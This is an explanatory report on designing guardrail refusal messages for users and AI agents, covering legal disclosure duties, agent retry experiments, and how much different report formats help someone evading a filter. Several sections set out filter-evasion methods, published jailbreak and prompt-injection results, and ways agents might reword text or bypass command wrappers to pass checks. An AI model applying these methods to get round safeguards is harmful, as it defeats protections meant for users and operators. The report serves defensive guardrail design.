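Regulation B covers a lender that uses an AI classifier to deny credit, but not a chatbot's safety filter. It remained in force in 2026, and eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the government's online edition of the Federal Reserve version, was current to July 17.

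### Statements of reasons in the European Union

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers decisions closer to those a guardrail makes. It applies to hosting services, which store content that users provide. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a service must give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking its terms. Restrictions include removing a post and showing it to fewer people. If the service used automated means to reach the decision, it must disclose that in the statement too.

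The duty remained in effect in 2026. The European Commission runs a public database of these statements, and its *General FAQ* explains that the database's fields correspond to the information Article 17 requires.

Article 17 doesn't set a minimum or maximum number of reasons. If a platform's classifier removes a published post for fraud, the platform must give the post's author a statement that identifies this ground. If the platform relied on three rules, a statement naming only one would probably not be a "clear and specific" account of the decision. The article less clearly covers a chatbot that refuses a private request, because the service may not be restricting anything it hosts for the user.

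### The case for a full list and the reply

An honest user who has broken several rules benefits from seeing them all. She needs fewer submissions, and she can decide sooner whether the request is worth pursuing. Suppose the clinic never allows instructions about medicine in text messages, and the draft's only purpose was to give one. An employee who learns this on her second attempt has already removed the patient's name for nothing. A full list also lets her dispute one entry while she corrects the others. BankersOnline similarly advises lenders to give as many reasons as necessary, up to four, in language the applicant understands.

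Several violations reported together can show a developer a fault that no single one would. For example, if every blocked message lacks a phone number and contains a web link, someone has probably edited the template.

The argument against reporting every violated rule is that long lists confuse people and include mistakes. A false entry can lead a user to delete a harmless sentence, and one fault can appear twice when categories overlap. Some false entries are also unpleasant, such as the label "hate" on an innocent question about family gatherings.

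These are good reasons to clean up a list before showing it, but weaker reasons to show only the first entry, which can also be false. A list of ten entries is more confusing than a list of three, which is the argument for setting a limit.

### A short ranked list

A short ranked list shows the few entries that will help the reader most. The credit commentary ranks factors by how much they contributed to a denial, but this doesn't work when every broken rule is enough to block a text. Nor can an operator simply sort by score, because 0.9 from one check may be much less reliable than 0.9 from another. A guardrail could build the list this way instead:

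1. Run every check that can run, and merge entries that need the same correction.
2. Leave out anything that the guardrail will correct by itself, such as a name it will mask.
3. Put first any rule that the user can't satisfy without giving up the purpose of the request.
4. Order the other entries by how often each check proves right when it reports a violation.
5. Show up to four entries, each with a short correction, and state whether there are more.

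For the clinic's draft, the employee might see: "Not sent. Remove the instruction about the tablet, remove the patient's name and add the clinic's phone number." The message lists all three corrections without scores or category codes. She also needs a way to report a correction she thinks is wrong.

If a text breaks six rules and the message names only four, a user who corrects those four will expect the text to pass. A note that two more violations remain prepares her for another attempt. If every correction works, she needs three submissions in total, compared with two if the message lists every violation and seven if it lists only the first. When a text has four or fewer violations, the short list takes the same number of submissions as the full one.

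The limit of four is a starting point taken from credit decisions, and an operator could adjust it after a trial. A developer who wrote the rules should still be able to open the full list, including the scores and the checks that passed, because the error may be in a rule rather than the user's text.

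## What to tell an AI agent that will try again

The message a guardrail sends to a blocked AI agent can lead the agent to a permitted version of its action, leave it repeating the same call, or help it do the forbidden thing in another way.

### From a blocked call to the next attempt

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to exchange a pair of shoes for a more expensive pair:

1. The agent proposes a tool call with the order number, the new shoes and a gift card to pay the difference.
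2. The guardrail checks the call before the shop's system receives it. The customer hasn't confirmed the exchange, and the gift card isn't on the customer's account.
3. The guardrail blocks the call. The program that runs the agent adds the guardrail's message to the conversation, where the tool's result would have gone.
4. The agent writes its next step from the whole conversation, including the message. It might repeat the call, change it, ask the customer something or give up.
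5. If the next step is another tool call, the guardrail checks that too, and it counts as a second submission.

The message in step 3 could be a bare denial, or it could list the failed rules with a hint for each. These two versions are adapted from an example by Sankar and colleagues:

```
BARE DENIAL
The call did not run.

DENIAL WITH FAILED RULES AND HINTS
The call did not run.
Confirmation: the customer has not confirmed this exchange.
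   Hint: ask the customer to confirm it.
Payment: this gift card is not on the customer's account.
   Hint: use a payment method from the account.
```

After the bare denial, the agent can't tell a missing confirmation from a wrong card or a brief outage. Repeating the call would make sense after an outage but is useless here.

### Bare denials and explained denials compared

Sankar and colleagues tested both kinds of message with their LEANGUARD guardrail on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The 278 tasks came from a shop, an airline and a phone company, and a language model played the customer. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, attempted every task once without a guardrail, once with bare denials and once with denials that listed the failed rules and gave a hint.

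| Result for all five models | No guardrail | Bare denial | Failed rules and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Actions recovered | – | 34 | 48 |
| Runs flagged by a judge model | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

An action counts as recovered if the guardrail blocked it, then allowed it once the agent had met the missing requirement. Agents recovered 9.1% of blocked actions after explained denials, compared with 5.5% after bare ones (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 2% of the time if the messages had no effect). They also repeated the same call and got another denial less often, 22% of the time after an explained denial compared with 30% after a bare one. The smallest model didn't improve on that measure, and it recovered five actions with either message.

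The effect on completed tasks is less certain. The rise from 68.9% to 70.9% is 28 more tasks out of 1,390, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the simulated customer could behave differently each time. Recovered actions can explain only some of the rise, because the number of successful runs that included one increased by just ten, from 25 to 35. Explained denials may have helped in other ways, such as by getting agents to drop a hopeless action sooner.

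The largest model completed 75.9% of tasks with bare denials and 71.2% with explanations, even though its recovered actions rose from 3 to 10. It completed 43 tasks only with bare denials. In 35 of them, the guardrail never blocked anything in the run with explanations, so the explanations can't have caused the failure. The other four models gained between 2.2 and 5.8 points with explanations, and some of those gains could be accidental in the same way.

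The last row of the table covers calls that went ahead but, according to the judge, broke the company's written policy. The judge was the largest of the five models. The formal rules cover only part of the written policy, so explanations could in principle help an agent satisfy the formal rules while still breaking the written ones. The rise from 5.6% to 6.5% is weak evidence of this (p = 0.30). The judge also made mistakes. For example, it couldn't see the record showing that the customer's phone was abroad, so it wrongly flagged 18 runs in which the agent had switched on roaming.

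The experiment therefore supports giving agents a reason and a hint instead of a bare denial. Agents that got both repeated fewer blocked calls and recovered more legitimate actions, but the experiment doesn't establish that they completed more tasks. It also can't separate the effect of naming the rule from that of the hint, and no group of agents saw only the first failed rule.

A similar guardrail had better results with stronger models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that returns feedback when it blocks a call, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the airline and shop tasks. Average success rose from 74.7% without the guardrail to 81.5% with it on the airline tasks, and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. With LEANGUARD's explained denials, success on the shop tasks fell from 73.9%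 to 66.0%. The two guardrails also enforce different rules, so the stronger models may not be the reason for the better results. Because the comparison is with no guardrail at all, it can't show how much the feedback contributed.

### Exact checks and critique by another model

An agent can follow feedback only if the feedback is clear and doesn't change from one attempt to the next. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) compared two sources of feedback for coding agents. Developers often guide these agents with a file of written instructions, which ContextCov turns into small programs that check the agent's commands and code. When ContextCov blocks a command, its message quotes the instruction, such as "NEVER use npm run compile", and suggests a permitted alternative.

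The same agent tried to fix 300 bugs with the instructions alone, with critiques from another language model, and with messages from the exact checks. It had up to five rounds of correction with either kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Code with no violations | Bugs fixed | Average rounds | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67.0% | 53.0% | – | – |
| Critique by another model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 | 28% |
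| Exact checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 1.67 | 10% |

The first column is biased towards the exact checks because they both guided the agent and scored its code. The 50.3% needs particular caution because Sharma reports exactly the same count of clean results and the same average number of violations when the critic scores this group's code, an unlikely coincidence. The number of bugs fixed is better evidence because it comes from the benchmark's own tests. The exact checks beat both alternatives on that measure, but by only four or five points.

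An exact check can still be wrong, and it will then be wrong in the same way every time. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in existing code and confirmed 83% of them. An agent that obeys every message would also change code to fix the 17% they did not confirm.

### One violation at a time or all at once

Repairing faulty database queries gives a closer comparison between partial and full lists. Language models often write queries in SQL, the standard database language. A common way to fix errors is to run the query and send the database's error message back to the model, but the database usually stops at the first error. In *Post-SQLFix*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead analyse the query without running it and report every violation they can detect.

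In one example, a query that looks up the district for an order has two faults. It uses the reserved word "order" as a table name without quotation marks, and it uses a column from a table that it never references. The database reports only the first fault until the model fixes it. Repairing the query this way took three rounds because the model kept reintroducing one fault while fixing the other. When both faults were reported together, the first accepted repair fixed them both.

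The system also restricts which repairs it accepts. Let V be the set of violations in the current query, V′ the set in the proposed repair and H the set that earlier repairs have already removed. The main conditions are:

accept only if |V′| < |V| and V′ ∩ H = ∅

Each repair must reduce the number of violations without bringing back any that the model has already fixed. A further check rejects changes to parts of the query that didn't need to change. The model gets five attempts to improve each accepted version, so a query that starts with n violations gets at most 5n attempts.

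The clinic's text message shows why both conditions matter. The draft broke the rules on identifiers, medicine instructions and the phone number. Suppose an agent first removes the patient's name, which leaves two violations. It then deletes the medicine instruction and adds the phone number, but puts the name back. The count has fallen from two to one, but the system would reject the new draft because the identifier violation has returned.

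To apply these conditions, a guardrail must run every check and record every violation. It could still disclose one violation at a time and use the full list internally to reject a correction that creates new problems.

With queries from two existing systems, the average number of rounds fell from 2.81 to 1.18 for the first and from 2.00 to 1.37 for the second. This doesn't isolate the effect of full lists, because the model also received suggested fixes and the system rejected bad repairs. In the first system, 72 queries were still broken with the database's messages, compared with 16 with the complete new method and 52 with the new method without suggested fixes. The suggestions therefore probably account for much of the new method's advantage.

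Reporting everything at once can also give a model too much to handle. Lin, Fierro and colleagues (2027), in *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair*, study databases that describe a building's equipment and how it connects. A damaged database may contain more violations than a model can reason about together, but repairing related violations separately may produce worse results. Their system therefore works in groups:

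1. It checks the whole database and groups violations that involve the same equipment, up to a size limit.
2. It gives the model the group with the most violations.
3. After the repair, it checks the whole database again and forms new groups, because one repair can remove or create violations elsewhere.

The main experiment varies whether the model can consult the building's documents, so it doesn't measure the effect of grouping. A guardrail with a dozen rules will rarely produce a list of violations long enough to need grouping. It could matter more for an agent that changes hundreds of records or files in one action.

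None of these experiments isolates the effect of reporting one violation instead of all of them. For a clean test, researchers could save the conversation when the guardrail first blocks a call that breaks several rules. They could then continue from that point many times with the same agent and guardrail, showing the agent either one failed rule or the full list. Starting every run from the same point would remove most of the accidental differences that complicate the LEANGUARD results.

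### Requirements the agent can meet and prohibitions it can't

After some denials, an agent has to do something else before it tries again, while other denials should end the attempt. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials by what would have fixed them. The last column gives examples of messages a guardrail could send.

| What would fix the call | Denials | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that belongs to the agent | 534 | "Only the customer can use this tool." |
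| An earlier step | 298 | "Verify the customer's identity first." |
| Different values in the call | 252 | "Refund to the original payment method." |
| The customer's approval | 185 | "Ask the customer to confirm." |
| Nothing, because the action is already done | 191 | "Already done. Do not repeat." |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids it | 153 | "Not allowed. Stop and tell the customer." |

About a fifth of the denials (344) had no fix. An agent that kept trying after one of these could only waste attempts or find a gap in the rules. For other applications, Sankar and colleagues also tested a policy that always forbids eight operations, such as erasing audit logs. No change to a call that erases a log would make it acceptable, so a hint about how to change the call can only do harm.

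The form of a rule doesn't always show which kind it is. LEANGUARD's policy language has a separate type for prohibitions, but the τ²-bench policies express every prohibition as a requirement. For example, an agent can't make a non-refundable ticket refundable, even though "The ticket must be refundable" is worded as a condition to meet. Policy writers should therefore mark each rule as one the agent can meet, one the customer can meet or one nobody can meet.

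This distinction affects which violations the guardrail should report. Suppose an agent tries to cancel a non-refundable ticket without the customer's confirmation. If the guardrail checks confirmation first and reports only the first failure, the agent asks the customer to confirm a cancellation that the airline will never allow. If the guardrail reports both failures, the agent might still ask for confirmation first because that is something it can do. The guardrail should run both checks and report only the prohibition.

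For some fixable denials, the guardrail could suggest a complete corrected call. Sankar and colleagues built a search that changes a call's values and proves that the policy allows the result. It found a correction for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong values, usually within a few milliseconds. Most corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the experiment, so no agent received its suggestions. An agent would still have to ask the customer, who might not want the corrected version.

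A guardrail's verdict can specify whether the agent should revise its plan or stop. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guardrail that answers "proceed", "update" or "refuse". An "update" comes with an explanation so that the agent can remove the harmful part of its plan and finish the rest. A "refuse" also comes with an explanation, but the agent then writes a refusal to the user and the run ends without another tool call.

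A guardrail that chooses "refuse" too often keeps agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The researchers attacked four agents by planting instructions in the results of their tools. With an untrained version of the guardrail, which refused more readily, 5.4% of the attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 26.5% of the users' legitimate tasks. With the trained version, 7.8% of the attacks succeeded and the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. When only part of a plan is forbidden, the guardrail should therefore stop that part and let the agent continue with the rest.

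### When a hint invites a reworded version

An agent can learn from a hint how to comply, or only what the check reacts to. Which one it learns depends largely on whether it can pass the check just by writing something different.

LEANGUARD's confirmation rule accepts a customer's confirmation only from a separate record, which applies to one exact action and works once. If the agent writes that the customer has agreed, or reads this in a document, the check still fails. The hint "ask the customer to confirm" is safe because asking is the only way to satisfy the check.

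A rule about the reason for a cancellation is easier to get around. If the guardrail checks only the reason the agent enters in the call, and its message lists the accepted reasons, the agent can choose one the customer never gave. Palumbo and colleagues take the reason from the customer's words in the conversation, so an agent that changes only its call will still fail the check.

Checks that judge wording are the easiest for an agent to get past without fixing the problem. Suppose an agent drafts the clinic's text message and the guardrail blocks "Skip your blood pressure tablet that morning" as a medicine instruction. The agent might try "Most patients leave out their tablet that morning". The classifier may accept this, but the patient would read it as the same instruction. A hint such as "avoid telling the patient to skip medicine" would encourage that change. It is safer to tell the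 agent what the message should do instead: "Leave medicine out of this message and ask the patient to call the clinic."

Rules about commands have the same weakness if they name one tool when the developer cares about the result. An agent that can't install software with one program may use another. ContextCov tries to prevent this by interpreting instructions strictly. If a file tells the agent to use the installer pnpm, ContextCov blocks three common alternatives. But it does this by placing a wrapper in front of each program's usual name, so an agent that called the program by its full file path would bypass it.

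An agent can also satisfy every rule and still get the task wrong. In one query that Guo and colleagues tested, the user wanted the average number of schools opened per month. The database rejected the way the query calculated the average, so the model deleted the average. The new query ran without an error but answered a different question. Guo and colleagues' system rejects repairs that delete a protected part of the previous query, as this one did. It compares the new query with the old one, not with the user's question, so it can't catch a mistake that was already in the first query. A guardrail for an agent could also compare the revised action with the user's original request.

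### How many retries to allow

A retry limit stops an agent from looping without progress or testing one variation after another. The systems in this section differ in how they count attempts.

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| *OSGuard* | Two retries at the same point in a task | The run ends as a failure |
| Sun and colleagues | Three revisions of one planned step | The run ends without the tool call |
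| Sharma | Five rounds of correction | The code stays as it is, with any remaining violations |
| Guo and colleagues | Five attempts to improve each accepted version | The last accepted version stays |
| Lin and colleagues | Five rounds in a row without progress | The repair stops |

Agents rarely needed many revisions in the one system with detailed figures. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the guardrail settled on "proceed" or "refuse" after a single revision for 93.4% of "update" verdicts. Only 2.5% reached the limit, so a higher limit would have made little difference in those tests.

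The right limit also depends on what the guardrail reports. *OSGuard* allows three proposals in total at each point. If a call breaks three rules and the guardrail reports one at a time, the agent needs four proposals, as the clinic employee did, so the run would end just before it succeeded. A full list would keep the agent within the limit. An operator who discloses only the first failure should therefore allow more retries, or count only the attempts that fail to reduce the number of violations, which requires the guardrail to run every check.

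A retry limit can stop safe runs as well as unsafe ones. *OSGuard* tested a computer-using agent on 45 tasks that it could complete either safely or unsafely. Without a guardrail, 28 runs were safe and 17 were unsafe. With the guardrail, two runs reached the retry limit, one that had been safe without it and one that had been unsafe. Another unsafe run became safe after feedback, so the number of safe runs stayed at 28, while 15 were still unsafe. These counts are too small to show whether two retries is a good limit. The guardrail missed most of the unsafe actions, and no retry limit can correct that.

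Because agents often repeat identical calls, an operator might also want to reject repeats automatically. The program should reject a repeated call without a new check only if the facts that the rules depend on haven't changed. For example, after a customer confirms an exchange, the agent should send exactly the same call again, and the guardrail should now allow it.

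## How much each kind of report helps someone evading the filter

Someone trying to evade a filter learns from a block the same way an honest user does, by ruling out versions of the text that don't pass. Some reports let them rule out far more versions than others, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how many.

### A lock with several dials

Suppose a guardrail has k rules and accepts a text only if it passes all of them. For each rule, the writer can word the relevant part of the text in m ways, exactly one of which passes. Changing the wording for one rule never affects whether the text passes another. The writer starts with no idea which wordings pass and never repeats an attempt that is bound to fail. The totals below include the submission that finally passes.

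With a bare verdict, a block tells the writer only that this exact combination is wrong. There are mᵏ combinations, and the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. The expected number of submissions is therefore:

(mᵏ + 1) ÷ 2

With a first-failure report, each block names one broken rule and so rules out one setting for that rule. The writer changes that setting and leaves the others alone. For any one rule, the number of wrong settings tried before the right one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m − 1, which averages (m − 1)/2. Adding these up for all k rules, plus the submission that passes, gives:

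1 + k(m − 1) ÷ 2

With a full list, the writer can try a new setting for every broken rule at once, so the total depends on whichever rule takes the most tries. The chance that one rule is right within j tries is j/m, and the chance that all k are right is (j/m)ᵏ. Another submission is necessary only if at least one rule is still wrong. Adding up those chances gives:

m − [(1/m)ᵏ + (2/m)ᵏ + … + ((m − 1)/m)ᵏ]

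For a report that gives only the number of broken rules, the table's figures are based on a writer changing one setting at a time and checking how the number changes. Cleverer methods may need fewer submissions.

| Report | Ten rules, two settings each | Ten rules, four settings each |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 512.5 | About 524,000 |
| Number of broken rules | About 10 | About 16 |
| First-failure report | 6 | 16 |
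| Full list | About 2 | 3.9 |

The number of submissions the writer needs drops by far the most when the guardrail reports anything beyond the verdict. With four settings per rule, naming one broken rule reduces that number by more than 500,000, and naming the rest reduces it by about 12 more. Withholding the names doesn't help much if the guardrail gives a count of broken rules, because in this case the count is as useful to the writer as the name of one rule.

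More detailed reports save honest users and evaders the same number of submissions, but honest users can't make as many. A program that submits one text per second would need about six days to pass the filter with bare verdicts, 16 seconds with first-failure reports and 4 seconds with full lists. A person correcting a message by hand would give up within the first few minutes. Reporting only the first failure instead of the full list offers hardly any protection against an automated evader with unlimited attempts, because it adds only 12 seconds.

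Those 12 submissions matter much more if the guardrail limits attempts. If it allows five, a writer who gets a full list always succeeds, because no rule needs more than four tries. With first-failure reports, the writer succeeds about once in 1,000 times, and with bare verdicts about once in 210,000. The same limit would stop nearly every honest user who started from random settings and saw only first failures.

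### Drafts that break only a few rules

Few people start from random settings. Even with only two settings per rule, a random draft would break five of the ten rules on average. In the test by Mo and colleagues, about two thirds of the unsafe conversations fell into a single category. The next table therefore starts with a draft that breaks one, two or three of the ten rules, again with two settings per rule. A writer who gets a bare verdict tries correcting each rule alone, then every pair, then every group of three.

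| Rules broken by the draft | Bare verdict | First-failure report | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 116.5 | 4 | 2 |

If a text breaks only one rule, a full list helps an evader no more than a first-failure report does. With a bare verdict, the evader needs only 4.5 more submissions on average. That is weak protection, although the figure assumes that the evader knows the ten rules. If the rules are secret, naming one also reveals that it exists, which could help an evader more than saving those submissions.

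### Guessing games with the same feedback

Mathematicians have studied similar problems as guessing games. In the board game Mastermind, one player hides a row of four pegs, each in any of six colours. After each guess, the guesser learns how many pegs are the right colour in the right place and how many are a right colour in the wrong place. There are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible rows, so a guesser told only "right" or "wrong" would need 648.5 guesses on average. With the two numbers, the best strategy never needs more than five guesses, according to *Learning Multiple Secrets in Mastermind* (2024), even though the numbers don't show which pegs are correct.

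A version of the game that reports only the number of correct positions is equivalent to a guardrail that reports how many rules a text broke. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) establishes how the difficulty of this version grows. With k positions and m colours, the expected number of guesses under the best strategy that can use random choices grows in proportion to:

k × log m ÷ log k + m

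For two colours, the number of guesses needed is roughly k/log k, a result Erdős and Rényi had reached in 1963. With a bare pass-or-fail verdict, each added rule doubles the number of combinations to search. When there are enough rules, a count of the broken rules helps an evader more than the name of the first one, because k/log k grows more slowly than the roughly k/2 submissions needed with a first-failure report. An operator with hundreds of rules who replaces the name of a broken rule with a count may therefore be helping a skilled evader while making the report useless to most honest users.

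Afshani, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *The Query Complexity of a Permutation-Based Variant of Mastermind*, studied a game in which feedback stops at the first mistake. The player guesses a hidden string of zeros and ones and learns how many positions are right before the first wrong one. If the player knows the order in which the game compares the positions, this count identifies the first mistake, as a first-failure report does. Earlier research had shown that this version takes about k/2 guesses for long codes, in line with the formula for two settings.

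Afshani and colleagues studied games in which the order of checking is secret, so the player might learn that six positions were right before the first mistake, but not which six. They proved that the number of guesses needed grows in proportion to k log k for a strategy without random choices and to k log log k for one with them. Hiding the order makes the game harder, but far less so than giving only a bare verdict.

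A guardrail that shows only "blocked" but stops at the first failure resembles the secret-order game, because an evader who times the responses may learn how many rules the text passed before failing, but not which rule it failed. With ten rules, a search using that information would take a few dozen submissions at most, compared with an average of 512.5 if response times gave no information. Real response times also vary with text length and server load, so the signal would be noisier than in the game.

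### Starting from a message that passed

The figure of 512.5 assumes the writer has never seen the guardrail accept anything. In practice, anyone can send a harmless message and see it pass. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) analysed how much that helps.

Lowd and Meek assume that the adversary has one message the filter accepts and one it blocks, and can submit any other message to learn whether the filter accepts it. Each message has n features, such as whether it contains a particular word. A cost function measures how much each change reduces the message's value to the adversary. For a spammer, removing the product's name would reduce that value more than removing most other words. The adversary wants an accepted message with the lowest possible cost, or close to it. Lowd and Meek ask whether the number of submissions needed grows polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of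 n, or exponentially, as it does for the lock.

Some filters are hard to evade. If a filter accepts only two messages and the adversary knows the less valuable one, they can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search, much like guessing the combination of a lock.

Other filters are much easier to map. Suppose a filter blocks any message that has at least one forbidden feature. An adversary can start from an accepted message and change one feature at a time, and each change that causes a block identifies a forbidden feature. With n features this takes n submissions, even if the filter reports only whether it blocked each message. The method works because the accepted message already satisfies every rule, so each change tests a single rule.

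Many spam filters of the time were linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight, add up the weights of the features in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that when features are either present or absent, an adversary can always find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a polynomial number of yes-or-no answers. They also proved that deciding whether a single feature can ever affect the verdict may be computationally intractable, but the adversary does not need to work out how the whole filter behaves to find such a message.

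They tested the method on two types of spam filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. When the adversary could use 1,000 words, the median run took between 9,000 and 25,000 submissions, depending on the filter and the list. With 23,000 dictionary words, the medians were 119,000 and 261,000, and the longest run took almost 6.5 million. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of 1,000 words would be impossible.

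In more than half the runs, the accepted message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The method could not start in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, because no change to the words in the body altered the verdict. The medians exclude those runs. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, not to keep submissions low, so a determined spammer might have needed fewer submissions.

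A later paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), extends the polynomial result to filters whose accepted or blocked region is convex, so that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. It assumes that the filter doesn't change during the attempts. The classifiers in today's guardrails are neural networks, whose regions need not be convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. But both papers weaken the case for relying on bare verdicts, because they show that an evader can sometimes locate a filter's boundary efficiently without seeing a reason.

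### Where the model fails

The lock model treats rules as independent, but real rules can interact. Shortening a text to meet a length limit might delete a notice that another rule requires. The right setting for one rule then depends on the others, and a writer who follows the report may keep breaking one rule while fixing another, as the language model did with the faults in a database query. Interactions increase the number of submissions needed under first-failure reports and full lists. The bare-verdict formula doesn't change as long as one combination passes, because the writer is already searching through whole combinations. The gap between the kinds of report is therefore smaller than in the table.

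Real classifiers also respond by degrees. In the guardrails that McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built and attacked, many versions of a text may score below the classifiers' thresholds, whereas the lock has only one passing combination. If w of N combinations pass, the expected number of submissions with a bare verdict is:

(N + 1) ÷ (w + 1)

Ten rules with four settings each give 1,048,576 combinations. If 1,000 of them pass instead of one, the expected number of attempts falls from about 524,000 to about 1,050. A report that includes the score would help the evader still more, because it would show whether a change brought the text closer to passing even when the guardrail blocked both versions.

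To be useful to an evader, a harmful request must stay harmful as well as pass the filter. If each correction independently has an 80% chance of leaving the request useful, the chance that it is still useful after ten corrections is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An honest user and an evader would get a text accepted after the same number of submissions, but the evader's text would usually no longer be useful, and they would have to start again.

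The cost function in Lowd and Meek accounts for this loss of value. So do McKenzie and colleagues, who judge each answer against the original harmful request, so an attacker gets no credit for a harmless answer to a watered-down version. An operator who measures evasion only by the number of blocked texts that eventually pass would count as successful attacks many honest corrections and many edits that made the text useless to an attacker.

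### Published attacks on classifiers

Experiments with real classifiers avoid the model's assumptions, but they rarely vary only the report. The attacks by McKenzie and colleagues succeeded on 71% of harmful test requests when the attacker could see whether the input classifier, the guarded model or the output classifier had blocked an attempt, and on 33% when the attacker had no access to the target pipeline during preparation. Knowing which component blocked a request shows the attacker how far it got, but not which rule it broke.

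The 38-point gap can't be attributed to disclosure alone, because the two attacks also differed in method and effort. In the 33% setting, the attacker received no feedback from the target, not even a bare verdict, and prepared on a substitute pipeline whose inner workings were fully visible. An existing attack that didn't adapt to the pipeline succeeded on none of the same requests, but it also used a different method. To isolate the effect of disclosure, a study would need to run the same attack against the same pipeline with a fixed number of submissions, changing only whether the refusal identifies the component.

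The UK AI Security Institute has shown that an attacker can evade a filter that reports only whether it flagged an input. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported using only that signal to get past the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025. This took roughly 660,000 queries for Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 for OpenAI's. These totals are close to the 524,000 in the table only by coincidence, since neither classifier works like a lock with ten dials.

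The queries cost about $330 and $210, or a small fraction of a cent each, so price alone wouldn't deter many attackers. However, developing the attack took months of research, and the researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues expect that the repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. The attack worked even though the classifiers gave no reasons for a block, but withholding those reasons may have forced the attacker to make enough attempts for the operator to notice. The researchers didn't test an attacker who could see a category or a list, so nobody knows how many of the 660,000 queries such a report would have saved.

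### Success by number of attempts

Some developers measure how an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts and publish the results in system cards, their reports on testing new models. The attacks are often prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. VentureBeat reported these success rates from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

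| Setting | 1 attempt | By 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% |
| Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% |

A single-attempt success rate of 17.8% badly understates the risk from an attacker who can try 200 times. But repeated attempts helped less than they would have if each were independent, in which case the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% long before 200. One explanation is that some test scenarios were easy to attack, while attacks on others almost always failed. In the coding environment, repeated attempts didn't help the attacker at all.

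The results are broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, but not by what the attacker learned from each failure. They therefore show how much repeated attempts help an attacker, but not how much more they would help if the system gave reasons.

Newer models have improved, although many of the published figures don't show what happens over repeated attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt-injection test. OpenAI gives a single refusal rate for each model in its tests of jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks: 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

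TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates per attempt. Attacks hidden in material from a tool succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time. The 3.77% rate doesn't establish how likely an attacker is to succeed over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once 54% of the time. If the same few scenarios always succeeded and the rest never did, retrying would leave the chance at 3.77%. An operator deciding how many retries to allow needs the success rate at that number of attempts, measured with the same refusal message users will see.

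In 2025, Anthropic invited the public to find a way past a version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for every target question. According to Davies and colleagues, participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats in seven days. Four of them got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak. The institute's automated attack on a later version used more than twice as many queries as there were chats in this challenge.

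Davies and colleagues say the deployed classifiers report only whether each query was flagged, but they don't specify what feedback participants in the public exercise saw. The low number of successes is therefore not evidence that reporting only this verdict helps evaders less than a more detailed report would.

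## Choosing who sees what, and making repeated attempts costly

Because honest users and evaders often see the same report, an operator has to limit what the report reveals and make the hundredth blocked attempt much harder than the first. Each of these defences also burdens honest users, for example by reducing their privacy, making them wait or giving them a refusal they can't understand.

### Keep the full record inside

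A full internal record lets an operator answer complaints and notice when one account keeps sending variations of the same request. OWASP's *Handle all Errors and Exceptions*, a checklist from a software security non-profit, recommends generic messages for users and more detail for incident investigators.

The main drawback is reduced privacy. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company uses this data only for safety and logs all human access to it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for business customers, notes that Anthropic keeps some data for longer. The stated purposes of retention include catching misuse spread over several requests and reducing false positives, so honest users may get fewer mistaken refusals.

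Secrets can also end up in a log by accident. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of people who type their password into the username box. A guardrail's log of privacy violations is bound to contain personal data, so the operator should mask the flagged passages and limit who can read them.

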